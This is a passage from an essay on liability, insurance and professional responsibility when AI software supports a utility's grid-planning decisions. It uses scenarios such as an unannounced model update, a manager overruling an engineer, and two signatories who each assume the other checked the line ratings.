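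The directive would not help a European utility recover the cost of the transformer. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, including death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data not used for professional purposes at all. If an overloaded line started a fire that burned down a house, the owner could try to claim from the software supplier. An engineer's failure to catch the error would not reduce what the supplier owed the owner, though the supplier might seek a contribution from her employer. The owner would still have to show that the planning software was defective and that the defect led to the fire, which could be difficult after years of other decisions.

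The directive also treats software, but not information, as a product. A sealed report is therefore unlikely to count, and the homeowner would usually have to prove negligence to claim from the engineer. So the software supplier could face a stricter standard than the engineer who signed the report.

### Contracts and insurance

The contract largely determines who bears a loss like the transformer. Gonzales, McDonald and McMullin (2026) warn that AI already does substantive work in design and construction, often without anyone asking what this means for liability. Software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability to the fees the customer has paid. If the utility paid 200,000 dollars for the surrogate, it could recover at most 2% of the transformer's cost. The limit also reduces the supplier's incentive to improve the model, because its expected loss from the weakness across its 50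 customers falls from 2.5 million dollars to 50,000.

A utility may not be able to negotiate unlimited liability, but it can ask for more specific promises. The supplier could agree to disclose known weaknesses, give notice before changing the model, keep old versions, and pay more if it breaks one of these promises. These terms also give the engineer information she needs before signing. A promise that the software is "fit for purpose" is less useful unless the contract states the purpose.

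An engineering firm should be equally careful about its own promises, because professional liability insurance generally covers a failure to use ordinary professional care but often excludes guarantees beyond that standard. A firm that promises a client error-free AI output may therefore have to pay for errors itself, even if it used ordinary care.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their coverage. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and management liability that applied to almost any use of AI. An exclusion for generative AI could apply to the language model that drafted the utility's report but not to the surrogate, while a broad one could apply to both and to the demand forecast.

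AI exclusions in insurance policies undermine the main advantage of holding the firm liable, which is that it can pay. A large utility might absorb a $10 million loss, but a small consulting firm with an AI exclusion could go bankrupt and leave the client with nothing. The firm should check how its policy defines AI before starting work, and the client should ask to see the exclusions.

### Who must explain what to whom

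The combined arrangement gives each participant in the utility's decision something to explain and somebody who can question the explanation.

| Who | What they must explain | To whom | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand specialist | The data, assumptions and range behind the forecast | The engineer | She refuses to use the forecast |
| Engineer | Why the combined result is fit for comparing the plans, and what her checks could have missed | The commission and the licensing board | The commission rejects the report, or the board disciplines her |
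| Planner | Why he recommends Plan B, including the value he gives a lost MWh | The commission | It rejects his recommendation |
| Utility's managers | Why they chose the surrogate, and what time and authority they gave the engineer | The commission, courts and insurers | The utility pays damages or can't pass the cost on to customers |
| Software supplier | How it tested the surrogate, which weaknesses it knows about and what it has changed | The utility and courts | It loses the contract or pays damages |
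| Commission | Why Plan B is worth its price, and how it answered the main objections | Courts and the legislature | A court sends the decision back |
| Auditor | What he examined, and how confident his conclusion is | The legislature and readers of his report | He loses the right to conduct audits |

The engineer doesn't have to explain how the supplier organised its training data, as long as she has enough evidence to rely on the surrogate. If the supplier withholds that evidence and her own tests can't replace it, she can't make up for the missing evidence by writing that the supplier is responsible.

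### A supplier changes the model without notice

Suppose the utility screens Plan A on Monday and Plan B on Thursday, and the supplier updates the surrogate on Wednesday without telling anyone. The new version misses more overloads, so Plan B looks better than it should.

If the contract required notice of updates, the supplier broke it and should pay for repeating the study. If the contract allowed updates at any time, the utility's managers accepted that risk when they signed it. The engineer's responsibility depends on whether she could have noticed the update. She was careless if the software displayed its version number and she never looked, but probably not if the supplier kept the number the same.

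In every version of the story, once she learns of the change, she has to tell the utility and redo the affected work, just as she would if a line rating turned out to be wrong after approval. Staying quiet would be wrong even if she had done nothing wrong before the discovery.

### A manager overrules the engineer

Suppose the engineer wants two more weeks to simulate unfamiliar outages, and her manager orders her to file the report now. If the results are good enough for the decision without those simulations, she can seal the report and state plainly that she did not run them. If they aren't, she should refuse to seal it. Sealing it and protesting to her manager by email would not be enough, because the commission would see only the seal.

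NSPE's code goes further when an engineer's judgment is overruled and lives or property are in danger. She must then notify her employer or client and any other appropriate authority, which for the utility could be the commission.

The manager may ask another engineer to seal the report instead. That engineer would need to examine the work and learn why her colleague refused, since otherwise she would be sealing a decision the manager had made. The manager is responsible for the pressure in either case, and if he is not an engineer, he may also have practised engineering without a licence.

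Managers can properly overrule engineers on other matters. If a manager prefers Plan A because the utility can't borrow another 40 million dollars, he has made a financial decision within his authority. The engineer can't withhold her seal from accurate calculations to stop him, but she would have a reason to object if he wanted her to raise the permitted load from 100% to 105% of a line's rating so that Plan A looked safer.

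### The AI outperforms every available reviewer

Suppose an AI system answers 97% of doubtful cases correctly and the best available engineer answers 90% correctly. If she overrules the system every time they disagree, the final answers are all hers, and 90% of them are right. Requiring her to approve each answer would then either make the results worse or turn her approval into a formality.

She can still take responsibility for deciding whether to rely on the system, because she is able to judge that. She can test it on cases whose answers later become known, set the conditions under which the utility may use it, arrange for it to stop when its performance falls, and send doubtful cases to an independent method. Her sign-off should describe that work. She can honestly write "I tested this system for this use and found that it met the stated standard", but "I reviewed these results" would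 suggest that her own judgment had improved them.

This doesn't work if nobody can test the answers in time. An AI system might forecast demand for 2035 better than any human, but its record on shorter-term forecasts is only partial evidence of that. Matthias is closest to being right in this case, because no signatory knows enough to be fully responsible for the forecast. The engineer should say so, and the commission should decide openly whether the likely benefits justify the risk.

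Whoever accepts the risk on the public's behalf should also arrange for someone to pay when the forecast is wrong. Hilbert mentions pooled insurance and government compensation schemes for vaccine injuries. A similar fund for AI-supported infrastructure could compensate people without first establishing who was at fault, but it would give suppliers and utilities little reason to be careful unless they had to pay more into it after causing losses.

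### Two signatories each assume the other has checked

Suppose the grid engineer assumes that the equipment department checked the line ratings before entering them in the register, and the department's engineer assumes that the grid engineer will check any rating that matters. Both then sign without anyone having checked the ratings.

A second signature can make checking worse even if both people do some of it. One engineer working alone might check 90% of the ratings. If two engineers each check only 60% because they expect the other to find any mistakes, and they choose which ratings to check independently, they leave

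0.4 × 0.4 = 16%

unchecked, compared with 10% for the engineer working alone.

Each of the two engineers is responsible for what their signature covered. If both signatures covered the line ratings, both engineers failed, and neither's failure makes the other's less serious. If neither covered the ratings, whoever divided the work is at fault, usually the coordinating engineer or the manager. Someone who suffers a loss may not have to settle how fault is divided first, because in some jurisdictions either party can be made to pay the full amount and then claim a share from the other.

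The utility can prevent most such cases by naming one person for each check and requiring them to confirm it before the report goes out. The grid engineer's verification record already includes an entry that nobody checked the line ratings on site. If the equipment department's engineer has to read and sign that entry, she can no longer assume that her colleague checked the ratings.
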